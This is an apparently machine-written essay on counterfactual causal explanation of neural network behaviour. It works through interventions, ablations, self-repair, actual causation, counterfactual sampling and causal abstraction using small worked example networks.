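# Counterfactual causal explanation of neural network behaviour, and whether it needs semantic content

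## The question and the ideas it rests on

A counterfactual causal explanation accounts for an event by naming a cause without which it would not have happened. Researchers now explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks in this way. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numbers, and nobody writes down in advance how it will solve the task. To find out, researchers pick out a state inside the trained network and claim that without it the network would have given a different output. They often also say what the state means. There is dispute over how much the explanation depends on that claim about meaning, and whether the explanation still holds if several meanings, or several ways of picking out the state, fit equally well.

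A simple case is a network that performs a same-or-different task. It receives two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, because both pairs match, and for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling and a frowning face, because neither pair matches. The answer is no for two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face, because only the first pair matches. The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it while pigeons have not, and that psychologists treat it as a test of abstract thought because the solver has to compare two relations.

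Suppose the network receives two diamonds and two smiling faces and answers yes. One explanation is that it answered yes because it had registered that the first pair match. Another is that the output would have been different if a particular group of activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, had been different. Both explanations can report the same experiment on the same numbers, but only the first mentions pairs and matching.

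The sentence about activations must be more specific to be true, because a slight change in their values would probably not change the output. A researcher can specify the change by naming another input: had these activations taken the values they take when the first two objects are a diamond and a square, the output would have been "no". This version mentions diamonds and squares only to describe the network's input, and it still assigns no meaning to the activations.

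### Activations, weights and interventions

A neural network receives an object, such as a diamond, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) gave each object its own vector, which was random in some experiments, and tested their networks on objects that had never occurred in training. Earlier critics had argued that networks of this kind could not learn sameness as a general relation. The networks succeeded on the new objects, so they cannot simply have memorised which objects go together. This success might suggest that such a network registers sameness.

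The numbers pass from input to output through layers, which are rows of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. An internal state is the set of activations in a part of the network for one input.

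Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs, and it made no errors on new objects. They also describe a much smaller network, for a different task, that a reader can work through by hand. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and should answer true only if both are true. With rounded weights, its middle layer and its output are:

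h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output counts as true. On the input (0, 1), the activations are h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the output is −1.2, which counts as false, the correct answer.

An intervention sets an internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If a researcher keeps the input (0, 1) but sets h₁ to 1.34, the output becomes 1.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = 0.48, and the answer changes to true. The counterfactual "had h₁ been 1.34, the network would have answered true" expresses this result, which the researcher can obtain without deciding what h₁ means.

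None of the four possible inputs gives h₁ the value 1.34, however; the highest it reaches is 0.94. Researchers therefore often copy in a value that the state takes on another input, which is called an interchange intervention. Here, such interventions show that h₁ affects the output but does not fit its obvious meaning, "the first input is true". Copying in its value from the input (1, 0) changes the answer to true, but copying in its value from (1, 1), where the first input is also true, gives −0.26 and leaves the answer at false. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can establish that a component matters to the behaviour while leaving open several accounts of what the component does.

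### Causal models

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. The small network above is a causal model in which the activations are the variables and the weights supply the functions. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to such functions, which philosophers call causal mechanisms.

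A causal model can also be much simpler than a network. For the task with two pairs, Geiger, Harding and Icard use a circuit with seven binary variables. Four of them, A₁ to A₄, stand for the inputs. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. If both pairs match, B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. An intervention that sets B₁ to 0 stops it from depending on A₁ and A₂. B₁ and B₂ then differ, so C becomes 0. The model therefore has its own counterfactual, that the output would have been no if B₁ had been 0.

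Causal abstraction connects the circuit to a trained network. It is the relation in which matching interventions on a detailed model and a simpler one have matching results. A researcher who gives this kind of explanation is making a claim about what follows from changing B₁ in the simple model, and another about which part of the network corresponds to B₁.

### Vehicles and their content

The label B₁ does not refer to shapes, so reading it as "the first pair match" adds a meaning. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or numerical state that carries a meaning, from the semantic content, which is what the vehicle is about or means. Here the vehicle is a group of activations, and the semantic content is that the first two objects are the same.

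Interpretability researchers often blur the distinction between vehicles and their content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that the word "feature" sometimes refers to a component of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The difference matters because vehicles affect one another and eventually produce the output. On Williams and colleagues' account, content is the condition outside the network that makes sense of this chain of causes. But if vehicles do all the causing, it is not obvious why a causal explanation needs content.

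Content adds one thing that a bare causal model lacks, the possibility of error. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine that both faces are smiling and that someone sets B₂ to 0. If B₂ is treated only as a variable, it has a value, C follows from it, and neither value is mistaken. If B₂ has the content "the two faces show the same expression", its value is mistaken, and the mistake explains the wrong answer. Whether this is a better explanation or only a convenient way of talking depends on what gives a state its content, and philosophers have rival theories about that.

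Because it matters whether a state has content, a neutral term is useful. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the concept of representation, reserves "internal state" for a measured state that may or may not have content. Machine-learning researchers are less careful and often call any pattern of activations a representation.

### Three questions

It is easy to run together three questions about the explanation "it answered yes because it had registered that the first pair match".

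To show that a counterfactual causal explanation can be stated without semantic content, a researcher would have to write it using only variables, values and functions, then check that they hadn't reintroduced any meaning. This check is harder than it sounds. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found the relevant activations by searching for a part of the network that behaved like a variable for "the first two inputs are equal". That meaning guided their search, even if the finished explanation can be stated without it.

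Stating the explanation that way may lose something, because a sentence can be true and name the right cause, yet tell us less than another sentence about the same event. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a child who has mastered the task with shapes and faces and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she solves the task by judging sameness, we should expect her to manage pairs of arrows as well. A list of internal values recorded on diamonds and faces gives us no reason by itself to expect this. The example alone does not show whether the prediction depends on the content "same" or on the general form of the causal model, which would apply to arrows whatever anyone said its variables meant.

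Does the explanation stay true when interpretation is indeterminate? Interpretation is indeterminate only if several candidates would still fit equally well once all the evidence was in. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a run of studies on networks trained to carry out group operations (a family of algebraic tasks). One team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory, a branch of algebra. Another argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and a third then found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that covered both. Better analysis improved on the earlier explanations, so the disagreement between them did not show that interpretation was indeterminate. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations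 of one network or expect a single one.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In particular, a statement that makes no use of semantic content can still be indeterminate, because it refers to activations and variables that somebody had to choose.

### Two things that "interpretation" can mean

In philosophy, to interpret a state usually means to assign it a meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that a theory of representation must explain how a state can have one determinate content when it stands in causal or statistical relations to many things. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. The same doubt arises for the network with the two pairs. Its activations might mean that the two shapes are the same, or only that the two lists of numbers are the same, and within the task each condition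 holds whenever the other does. An explanation suffers from content indeterminacy when several meanings fit the same causal variables equally well.

Interpretability researchers often use the word "interpretation" in a causal sense. For Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, an interpretation is a causal hypothesis that they test with interchange interventions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise defines interpretations as causal models. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for a mapping between its states and parts of the network's activations. This alignment map is a function that re-describes the activations so that parts of them match the algorithm's variables. Mapping indeterminacy occurs when several maps or several algorithms fit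 the same network equally well.

A second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how such a choice can arise. It also solves the task, but its two inner variables record whether the first pair match and what the final answer is. The second pair match exactly when these two values agree, so one can re-describe the circuit as though it had a variable for each pair, as the first circuit does. Some readers will think this re-description reports what the circuit was doing all along, and others will think it is a bookkeeping trick. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and would judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and control the network.

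Content indeterminacy and mapping indeterminacy may affect a counterfactual explanation differently. Two researchers who disagree only about meaning will still change the same activations and observe the same output, but if they use different maps, they may change different things. Content indeterminacy may still matter, because the explanation that mentions matching pairs makes a claim about meaning, and that claim could be false. Different maps might also agree on the counterfactual in question, so mapping indeterminacy need not undermine the explanation.

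### Why neural networks are a good test case

Philosophers raised these problems about minds and brains long before anyone raised them about trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard begin with an old thought experiment in which we can record all the activity in a brain, as finely as we like, and alter any part of it. Many authors have argued that even then we would be far from explaining thought. Nobody can test this claim on brains, but in a neural network a researcher can read every internal state, set any of them to any value and run the same input again, limited only by computing power.

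Experiments on animals are very different. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanently damaging it caused only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so the first result alone would have been misleading about what the region does. Experiments on networks can mislead in a related way, because later components sometimes compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one. But in a network the researcher can also record every number involved in the compensation. If two interpretations still fit the network equally well after these measurements, the reason is not a lack of data.

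## What "had the model not produced this state" means, and how it is tested

A running network always produces some activations, so "had the model not produced this state" means "had the state taken some other value". A researcher who tests the claim has to choose that value.

### The replacement value

The small network described earlier, which should answer true only if both its inputs are true, shows how much depends on the choice. On the input (1, 1) it computes h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the output, 0.08, counts as true. To find out whether it answered true because of h₁, a researcher can leave the input and h₂ alone and overwrite h₁ in several ways:

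| Replacement for h₁ | Value | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.52 | false |
| Average over all four inputs | 0.30 | −0.22 | false |
| Average over the two inputs with x₁ = 1 | 0.77 | 0.25 | true |
| Value from the input (0, 1) | −0.34 | −0.86 | false |
| Value from the input (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.42 | true |

Three of the replacements change the answer and two do not.

An ablation is an overwriting meant to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation is the simplest kind, but Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally do not consider it principled unless zero is the unit's default value. Mean ablation uses an average over a sample of inputs, so the verdict can change with the sample, as it does in the table. The average may also be a value that never occurs. In an example Mueller repeats from Neel Nanda, the joint activations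 of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre. An interchange intervention avoids such values by using the state from another input. If the researcher picks that input at random, the procedure is a resample ablation, and its result depends on the draw. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found so much variation between draws that they recommend a reasonably large sample.

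A researcher may also want to remove something that several activations carry jointly. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 always adds 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂, so (0.94, 0.34) is the direction in which x₁ moves the middle layer. Removing that direction from the state on (1, 1) leaves h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the output falls to −1.2. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe how researchers apply the same operation to language models, hypothesising that particular directions encode concepts such as gender or grammatical number. The operation still sets the part of the state along the direction to zero, and the researcher must also choose the direction.

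A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of single attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, replacing the output with zeros (zero ablation) could raise the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to it. This happened because a normalisation step divides the sum of all the components' outputs by its overall size. Without the head, the sum was smaller, so the division magnified the other components' contributions. A researcher who relied on zero ablation alone might conclude that the head had been lowering the correct token's logit.

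Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such replacements on one scale. They pair the actual input with one that should get the opposite answer, and compare the values that the state takes on the two. If m is the midpoint of these values, and Δ is the value on the partner input minus the value on the actual one, then a replacement v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

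A dose of 1 leaves the state unchanged, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner input. For h₁ on (1, 1), with (0, 1) as the partner, m is 0.13 and Δ is −0.94. Setting h₁ to zero is then a dose of about −0.28, setting it to its average over all four inputs is a dose of 0.36, and copying in its value from (1, 0) is a dose of 1.72. Copying in the value from (1, 0) removed nothing, because it moved h₁ further from its value on (0, 1). With (1, 0) as the partner, the doses would all be different, and setting h₁ to zero would be a dose of about 4.5.

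A counterfactual about an internal state is therefore contrastive, comparing the state with a particular alternative. The network answered true because h₁ was 0.60 rather than −0.34, but not because it was 0.60 rather than 0.94. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* makes a similar point about explanations that tell a rejected applicant which small changes would have led to acceptance. It argues that many of them are under-specified rather than false, partly because they leave out the range of alternatives.

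Here too, meaning can guide the choice of contrast without being part of the causal claim. Ahmad and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. They could then describe the contrast using only the activations.

### What else would have been different

After choosing a replacement value, we still have to decide what else would have changed. The small network answers false on the input (0, 1). If we overwrite h₁ with 0.94 and leave h₂ at 0.94, the answer becomes true, as the earlier interchange intervention showed. But h₁ is 0.94 only on the input (1, 0), so someone might reason that if h₁ had been 0.94, the input would have been (1, 0). In that case h₂ would have been 0.34, the output −0.52, and the answer still false.

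Philosophers call this second reasoning backtracking, because it infers an earlier difference from a later one. The two readings also differ on what would have happened had h₁ been 0.60. Overwriting h₁ leaves the answer at false, while backtracking leads to the input (1, 1) and the answer true. Backtracking fails as a test of what h₁ does because it also changes h₂, so the result cannot be attributed to h₁ alone. It also cannot be applied to a value such as 1.34, which no input produces.

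James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) excludes backtracking by defining what counts as an intervention on one variable to learn its effect on another. Buijsman quotes the four conditions in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. The intervention must cause the change in the variable and cut the variable off from its usual causes. It may affect the outcome only through that variable, and it must be statistically independent of any cause of the outcome that bypasses the variable. Overwriting h₁ in the computer's memory automatically satisfies the first three conditions, but a careless experiment can violate the fourth. If a researcher zeroed h₁ only on inputs where x₂ is 0, and compared the average output with the average on the other inputs, part of the difference would be due to h₂.

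David Lewis's 1973 account uses possible worlds instead. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds without C. An effect causally depends on a cause if it would have occurred with the cause and would not have occurred without it. Whether these conditions hold depends on how closeness is judged. Consider a world where the network received (1, 0) and ran normally, and another where it received (0, 1) and a single number in its memory changed for no reason. In a 1979 paper, Lewis argued for keeping the past as it was until shortly before the supposed change, even though this requires a small violation of natural law. By that standard, the closest world is the one where only the number in memory changed, and Lewis's account agrees with Woodward's.

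Without such a ranking, judging counterfactuals by closeness can allow backtracking again. Buijsman discusses an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which a stone breaks a window. It seems true that if the window had not broken, nobody would have thrown the stone, because this requires fewer changes than giving the window bulletproof glass. Programs that search for the smallest input change that would give a desired output also rely on closeness, which they measure with a formula for the distance between inputs.

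The interventionist reading is practical for trained networks because an experiment can determine whether the counterfactual is true, without anyone having to rank possible worlds. Woodward's conditions use the word "cause", so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms, as Lewis hoped to do. This matters little here, because the architecture already determines which activations feed into which.

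### Several sufficient causes and backup causes

A well-designed intervention can still miss a cause. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Something similar could happen in a network if a unit's activation levels off once it receives enough input and two earlier units can each bring it to that level. Overwriting either one would change almost nothing, so a search that tests one component at a time would miss both.

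In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of overdetermination in large language models, where causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect. Later experiments come closer to demonstrating it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined attention heads that use context to settle the sense of an ambiguous word in Pythia-14M, a very small model. At training step 2,000, removing two heads together did much more damage than removing either alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both, so any redundancy had largely disappeared.

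*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports 50 sets of heads whose joint removal produced a target result that no single head in the set could produce. The search built a set of several heads only when no single head was enough, so this finding is weaker evidence than the results of restoring the heads. Across all 54 sets, including those with a single head, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 items correctly after the removal. Restoring every head raised the median to 8, close to the intact models' 8.5, but restoring the best single head among those tested raised it only to 5.5.

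*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how hard it is to find the right set of heads. Removing the five heads most associated with continuing repeated sequences destroyed only 3.6% of GPT-2-large's gain on this task, and at most 63.7% in any model. Removing the larger community of heads around them destroyed 97.1% in Pythia-2.8B. But that community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing a control set that shared 222 heads with it destroyed 90.5%, so the experiment does little to identify which heads the model relies on.

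Dependence also fails when there is a backup. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the break, but the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this preemption. McGrath and colleagues found something like it in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. Often a later attention layer then contributed more than before, and some later layers that had been suppressing the favoured token suppressed it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training and that earlier researchers had suggested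 as the source of backup behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair. They found it in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They traced perhaps 30% of it to the normalisation step and thought a single explanation unlikely.

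The figures in Rushing and Nanda's example could come from a dormant backup that adds 0.3 when the head is removed, or from a component that subtracts 0.3 in response to the head and stops when the head is removed. Removing the head altogether cannot distinguish these cases, so Ahmad and colleagues have since proposed varying the strength of the signal instead. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons per model that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then measured how 81 later components responded as they weakened the signal in these neurons.

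The responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on would stay at its resting level up to some point and then rise. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at two doses in between fairly well. On this account, the counterweights already opposed the signal before the ablation, and the ablation produced the compensation by releasing that opposition.

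The evidence comes mainly from one task and from components selected because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The straight line also holds only between the state's values on the two paired inputs. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) supports part of the account. In its experiment, the standing suppression of copied tokens faded almost to nothing as ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one after another. But the response of backup heads grew at the same time, so the release of suppression may not be the whole explanation.

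### Holding other variables fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the counterfactual test by allowing the researcher to hold other variables fixed. Under the version in Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016), a variable's value is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. The value and the outcome must both have actually occurred. At least one other value of the variable must remove the outcome while a chosen set of other variables keep their actual values. The cause must contain no superfluous parts. In the case with the backup, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that is held fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw.

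The same test applies to McGrath and colleagues' small model of self-repair. The output is y = x + f, where x equals the input u, and f is 0 if x equals u and takes the value u otherwise. If u is 1, y is 1 whether x is 1 or 0, so y does not depend on x. But if a researcher holds f at its actual value of 0 and sets x to 0, y falls to 0, so x counts as a cause.

Researchers already measure two effects of changing a component. The direct effect is the change in the output when all the other components keep their values from the intact run, and the total effect is the change when the other components can respond. For Rushing and Nanda's head, the direct effect of removal is a loss of 0.5 and the total effect is a loss of 0.2. These figures are the same whether the later component becomes active only after the removal or was already counteracting the head in the intact run. An explanation of the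 form "without this state, the output would have been different" should specify which effect it refers to.

When Suzy and Billy both throw and either throw would be sufficient, Halpern's version counts the pair of throws as the cause. Neither throw is a cause on its own, because removing Suzy's makes no difference while Billy's is held in place. A researcher still has to search over sets of components, and there are far too many sets to test them all. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set step by step. He combines this with a second kind of intervention, which injects a high activation into an inactive component to see whether the behaviour appears.

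Holding variables fixed can also produce too many causes. McGrath and colleagues' second small model represents layers that erase what earlier layers added. In it, f is always −x, so y is always 0. If x is 1 and f is −1, holding f at −1 and setting x to 0 gives y = −1. Halpern's test therefore counts x = 1 as a cause of y = 0, even though y would have been 0 whatever the input. This could arise in practice, because McGrath and colleagues found layers that partly erase earlier contributions. Fixing some components while changing others can also put the network into a combination of states that it never enters by itself, which raises separate doubts about what the result shows.

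These problems come from the causal structure, and the proposed solutions add variables, sets of variables or further interventions. Assigning meanings to the rocks or the attention heads would not solve any of these problems.

### Chains of dependence

Showing that an input changes a state and that the state changes the output is not always enough to show that the output occurred because of the input. In another of Hall's examples, which Mueller uses, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder, since he would have been safe without it.

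In a network, a chain can also break because its links involve different contrasts. Suppose unit A raises unit B from 2 to 3, and the output would change if B fell to 0. B depends on A, and the output depends on B, but overwriting A only lowers B to 2, which leaves the output unchanged. Halpern's conditions that guarantee an unbroken chain rule out this case. They require that switching A to its alternative value gives B a value that changes the output while A stays at that alternative value.

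A component in a neural network can affect a second component that affects the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. Mueller expects this in most such chains, unless all the relevant information passes through the middle component. An earlier study of Pythia-70M kept only the components that changed the final output when the model continued a numbered list. It found a component that promoted the next item in a sequence, with nothing leading into it. Mueller took this component's activation as the outcome, searched again, and found earlier components that responded to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, then to increasing sequences. These components help to explain how the activation arises, but the first search missed them because it measured only effects on the final output.

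### Outputs drawn at random

A language model's network outputs a probability for every token. A separate step, the sampler, then usually draws one token at random using those probabilities. "It would not have produced this output" can therefore be a claim about the probabilities or about the sampled token, and researchers disagree about how to understand claims about the sampled token.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, imagine that a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. To find out how the answer would have continued with purple, one could change the word and run the model again. The sampler would then draw afresh, and the continuation might have nothing to do with the original. Chatzi and colleagues keep the random numbers from the first run. Their sampler picks the token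 t with the largest value of

log P(t) + u(t)

where P(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is a random number from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution. The counterfactual uses new probabilities and the old random numbers, and in their illustration the answer continues with the colour of lavender. Ravfogel and colleagues apply the same idea to interventions inside the network, and infer from the observed text which random numbers could have produced it. They found that interventions meant to affect gender also changed unrelated continuations.

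Samplers can agree on every probability and still give different counterfactuals. Beckers gives a general example in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, and adding numbers makes it easier to follow. Suppose a model says yes to prompt A 30% of the time and to prompt B 50% of the time, and that it received prompt A and said yes. Whether it would have said no to prompt B depends on the sampler. It certainly would have if every random number that gives yes on A gives no on B, and it certainly would not have if every such number also gives yes on B. Both samplers fit the same percentages, so counting answers cannot show which one the model uses.

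Chatzi and colleagues choose a sampler that keeps the observed token unless some other token has gained more in relative probability, so in this example the answer would still have been yes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such counterfactuals always favour the token the model actually produced. Beckers regards this as a bias, useful for some purposes and unhelpful for others, such as finding changes that would have led to a very different answer. He proposes treating the draw as pure chance. The counterfactual answer to prompt B is then whatever the model gives when it receives prompt B, and the probability of no is 50%.

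His main argument is that nobody intends the details of the sampler to be part of the model. Computers produce random numbers by a fixed procedure, which may start from the time on the clock. If those details counted, what the model would have output could depend on when it was run.

This is a reasonable account of what the model might have said, but a poor test of causes. In another of Beckers's examples, a system draws a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability whatever its input, and it has drawn 1. On his account, the number would almost certainly have been different if the input had been, although the input has no influence on it. The result also depends on which variables the causal model contains. Beckers's rule keeps an observed value whenever the variables that directly determine its probability are unchanged. If the causal model included a separate variable for the probabilities,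 which do not change with the input, the number would have stayed at 1.

An explanation that refers to an internal state can avoid the dispute by explaining the probability of an answer. It then claims that the answer would have been less likely had the state been different. The self-repair experiments do much the same, since they measure logits. Explaining why the model gave a particular answer on a particular occasion also requires an account of the random draw that selected it.

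### The objection that a network is a mathematical object

Buijsman objects to calling any of these explanations causal. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function, or at least an abstract piece of software distinct from any particular computer running it, and that abstract objects do not cause anything. The function in the small network assigns true to (1, 1) as necessarily as two and two make four. He still accepts counterfactuals, because some philosophers also use them for mathematics, with impossible worlds in which mathematical truths are false. He also thinks that changes inside a model meet Woodward's conditions once the word "cause" is removed from those conditions.

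An explanation should run only from the activations to the output, but mathematics does not supply this direction. Given output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, one can work out the output from h₁ and h₂, or h₁ from the output and h₂. Buijsman answers that any computer has to execute the steps in a certain order, so overwriting h₁ changes the output, while overwriting the output does not change h₁. But this answer relies on what happens on computers, where, as he accepts, the steps are causally linked.

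Other philosophers take the computation itself as the thing to explain. Buijsman quotes a 2021 paper by Erasmus and colleagues that describes both feeding an X-ray image into a network and processing it layer by layer as causal processes. McGrath and colleagues likewise treat the steps of the computation as a causal model. This seems right for the explanations discussed here, because "Why did it answer yes?" is a question about an event on a machine at a certain time. A researcher who overwrites h₁ changes the machine's memory, and the later steps run differently. A function can't be changed in this way, because replacing the formula for h₁ with a constant gives a different function.

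Buijsman's best point is that a run matches the model only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works. That is true, but the same condition applies to any simplified causal model of a machine, including a circuit diagram. His view better fits questions such as whether a classifier can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. A theorem shows that none can, except in special cases, and no intervention on a particular classifier would change that.

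Both sides would run the same experiments and expect the same results, and neither has to assign a meaning to h₁. But if the explanation is about a physical process, an activation of 0.60 is already a simplified description, because different chips store that number in different patterns of electrical charge. The causal model of activations and weights is then also a higher-level description of what the hardware does.

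## How causal abstraction states the explanation at a higher level

The same computer process can be correctly described as changes to bits of memory or as a series of assembly instructions. The second description is less detailed but still fully precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in setting out a theory of when a simpler causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. In interpretability, the detailed model consists of a network's activations and weights, and the simpler one is an algorithm, such as the circuit for the task with two pairs. Researchers already know every causal fact about the network at the detailed level, but they lack a description that a person can follow and that still gets the causes right.

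### Exact transformation

Call the detailed model L and the simpler one H. Run(L) stands for the values that all of L's variables take when it runs, and Lᵢ stands for L after an intervention i. To compare the two models we need a function τ that translates values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and a function ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω if

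τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(Hⱼ), where j = ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left side, a researcher intervenes on L, lets it run and translates the result. On the right side, the researcher translates the intervention, carries it out on H and lets H run. Both procedures must end with the same values. Giving a model an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables, so the condition covers ordinary runs too.

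Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this relation in 2017. They required only that some suitable ω exist, whereas Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues evaluate a particular pair of τ and ω, though they consider the difference inessential. Besides satisfying the equation, the translations must reach all of H's values and all the interventions on H under study, so that no part of H lacks a counterpart in L. If one intervention on L includes another, its translation must also include the other's translation. But ω need not cover every intervention on L, and the worked example below depends on this.

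If the condition holds, the two models agree on every counterfactual within the range of ω. For example, "had B₁ been 0, the output would have been no" is true of the circuit exactly when the matching statement about activations is true of the network. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that one such consistency equation covers several existing definitions of causal abstraction, which differ mainly in the interventions they compare. They also report that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

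### Constructive abstraction

The equation for exact transformation leaves open how τ arrives at a value for a high-level variable. In 2019 Beckers and Halpern gave an explicit definition of a narrower relation, constructive abstraction, in which τ works by grouping. Each high-level variable X receives its own group of low-level variables, written Π_X, and a function π_X that turns the group's joint values into a value of X. No low-level variable belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none. If v is a complete set of values for L, then τ computes each high-level variable separately:

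X = π_X(values of Π_X in v)

The same functions define ω, which translates only interventions that set whole groups of variables. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under this τ and ω. Beckers and Halpern also gave examples of exact transformations that no grouping can produce.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any grouping of this kind amounts to three operations. First, the researcher drops the variables that belong to no group and connects their causes directly to their effects. Next, each group becomes a single variable whose value is the list of the group's values. Finally, the researcher treats some of these lists as the same value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the last operation with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it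 is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Merging the shades into "red" and "not red" keeps the distinction that affects whether the bird pecks.

### A network built by hand

Trained networks are hard to check on paper, so Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of a small network themselves. It receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and its first hidden layer compares the members of each pair:

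g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

g₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  g₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let p be g₁ + g₂ and q be g₃ + g₄. The second hidden layer and the output are then:

k₁ = ReLU(p − q)  k₂ = ReLU(q − p)  k₃ = p  k₄ = q

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99 k₃ − 0.99 k₄)

The network answers yes if y is 0 and no if y is greater than 0. The last two terms must have minus signs, as in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' formula for a larger version of the network. With plus signs, y would be 1.98 if both pairs differed, and the network would wrongly answer no.

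The simpler model is the circuit with seven variables, in which B₁, B₂ and C each test whether two values are equal. Engineers call such a test an XNOR gate. The grouping pairs each xᵢ with Aᵢ, the units g₁ and g₂ with B₁, the units g₃ and g₄ with B₂, and y with C. The units k₁ to k₄ belong to no group. The functions that go with these groups are:

Aᵢ = xᵢ

B₁ = 1 if g₁ = g₂, and 0 otherwise

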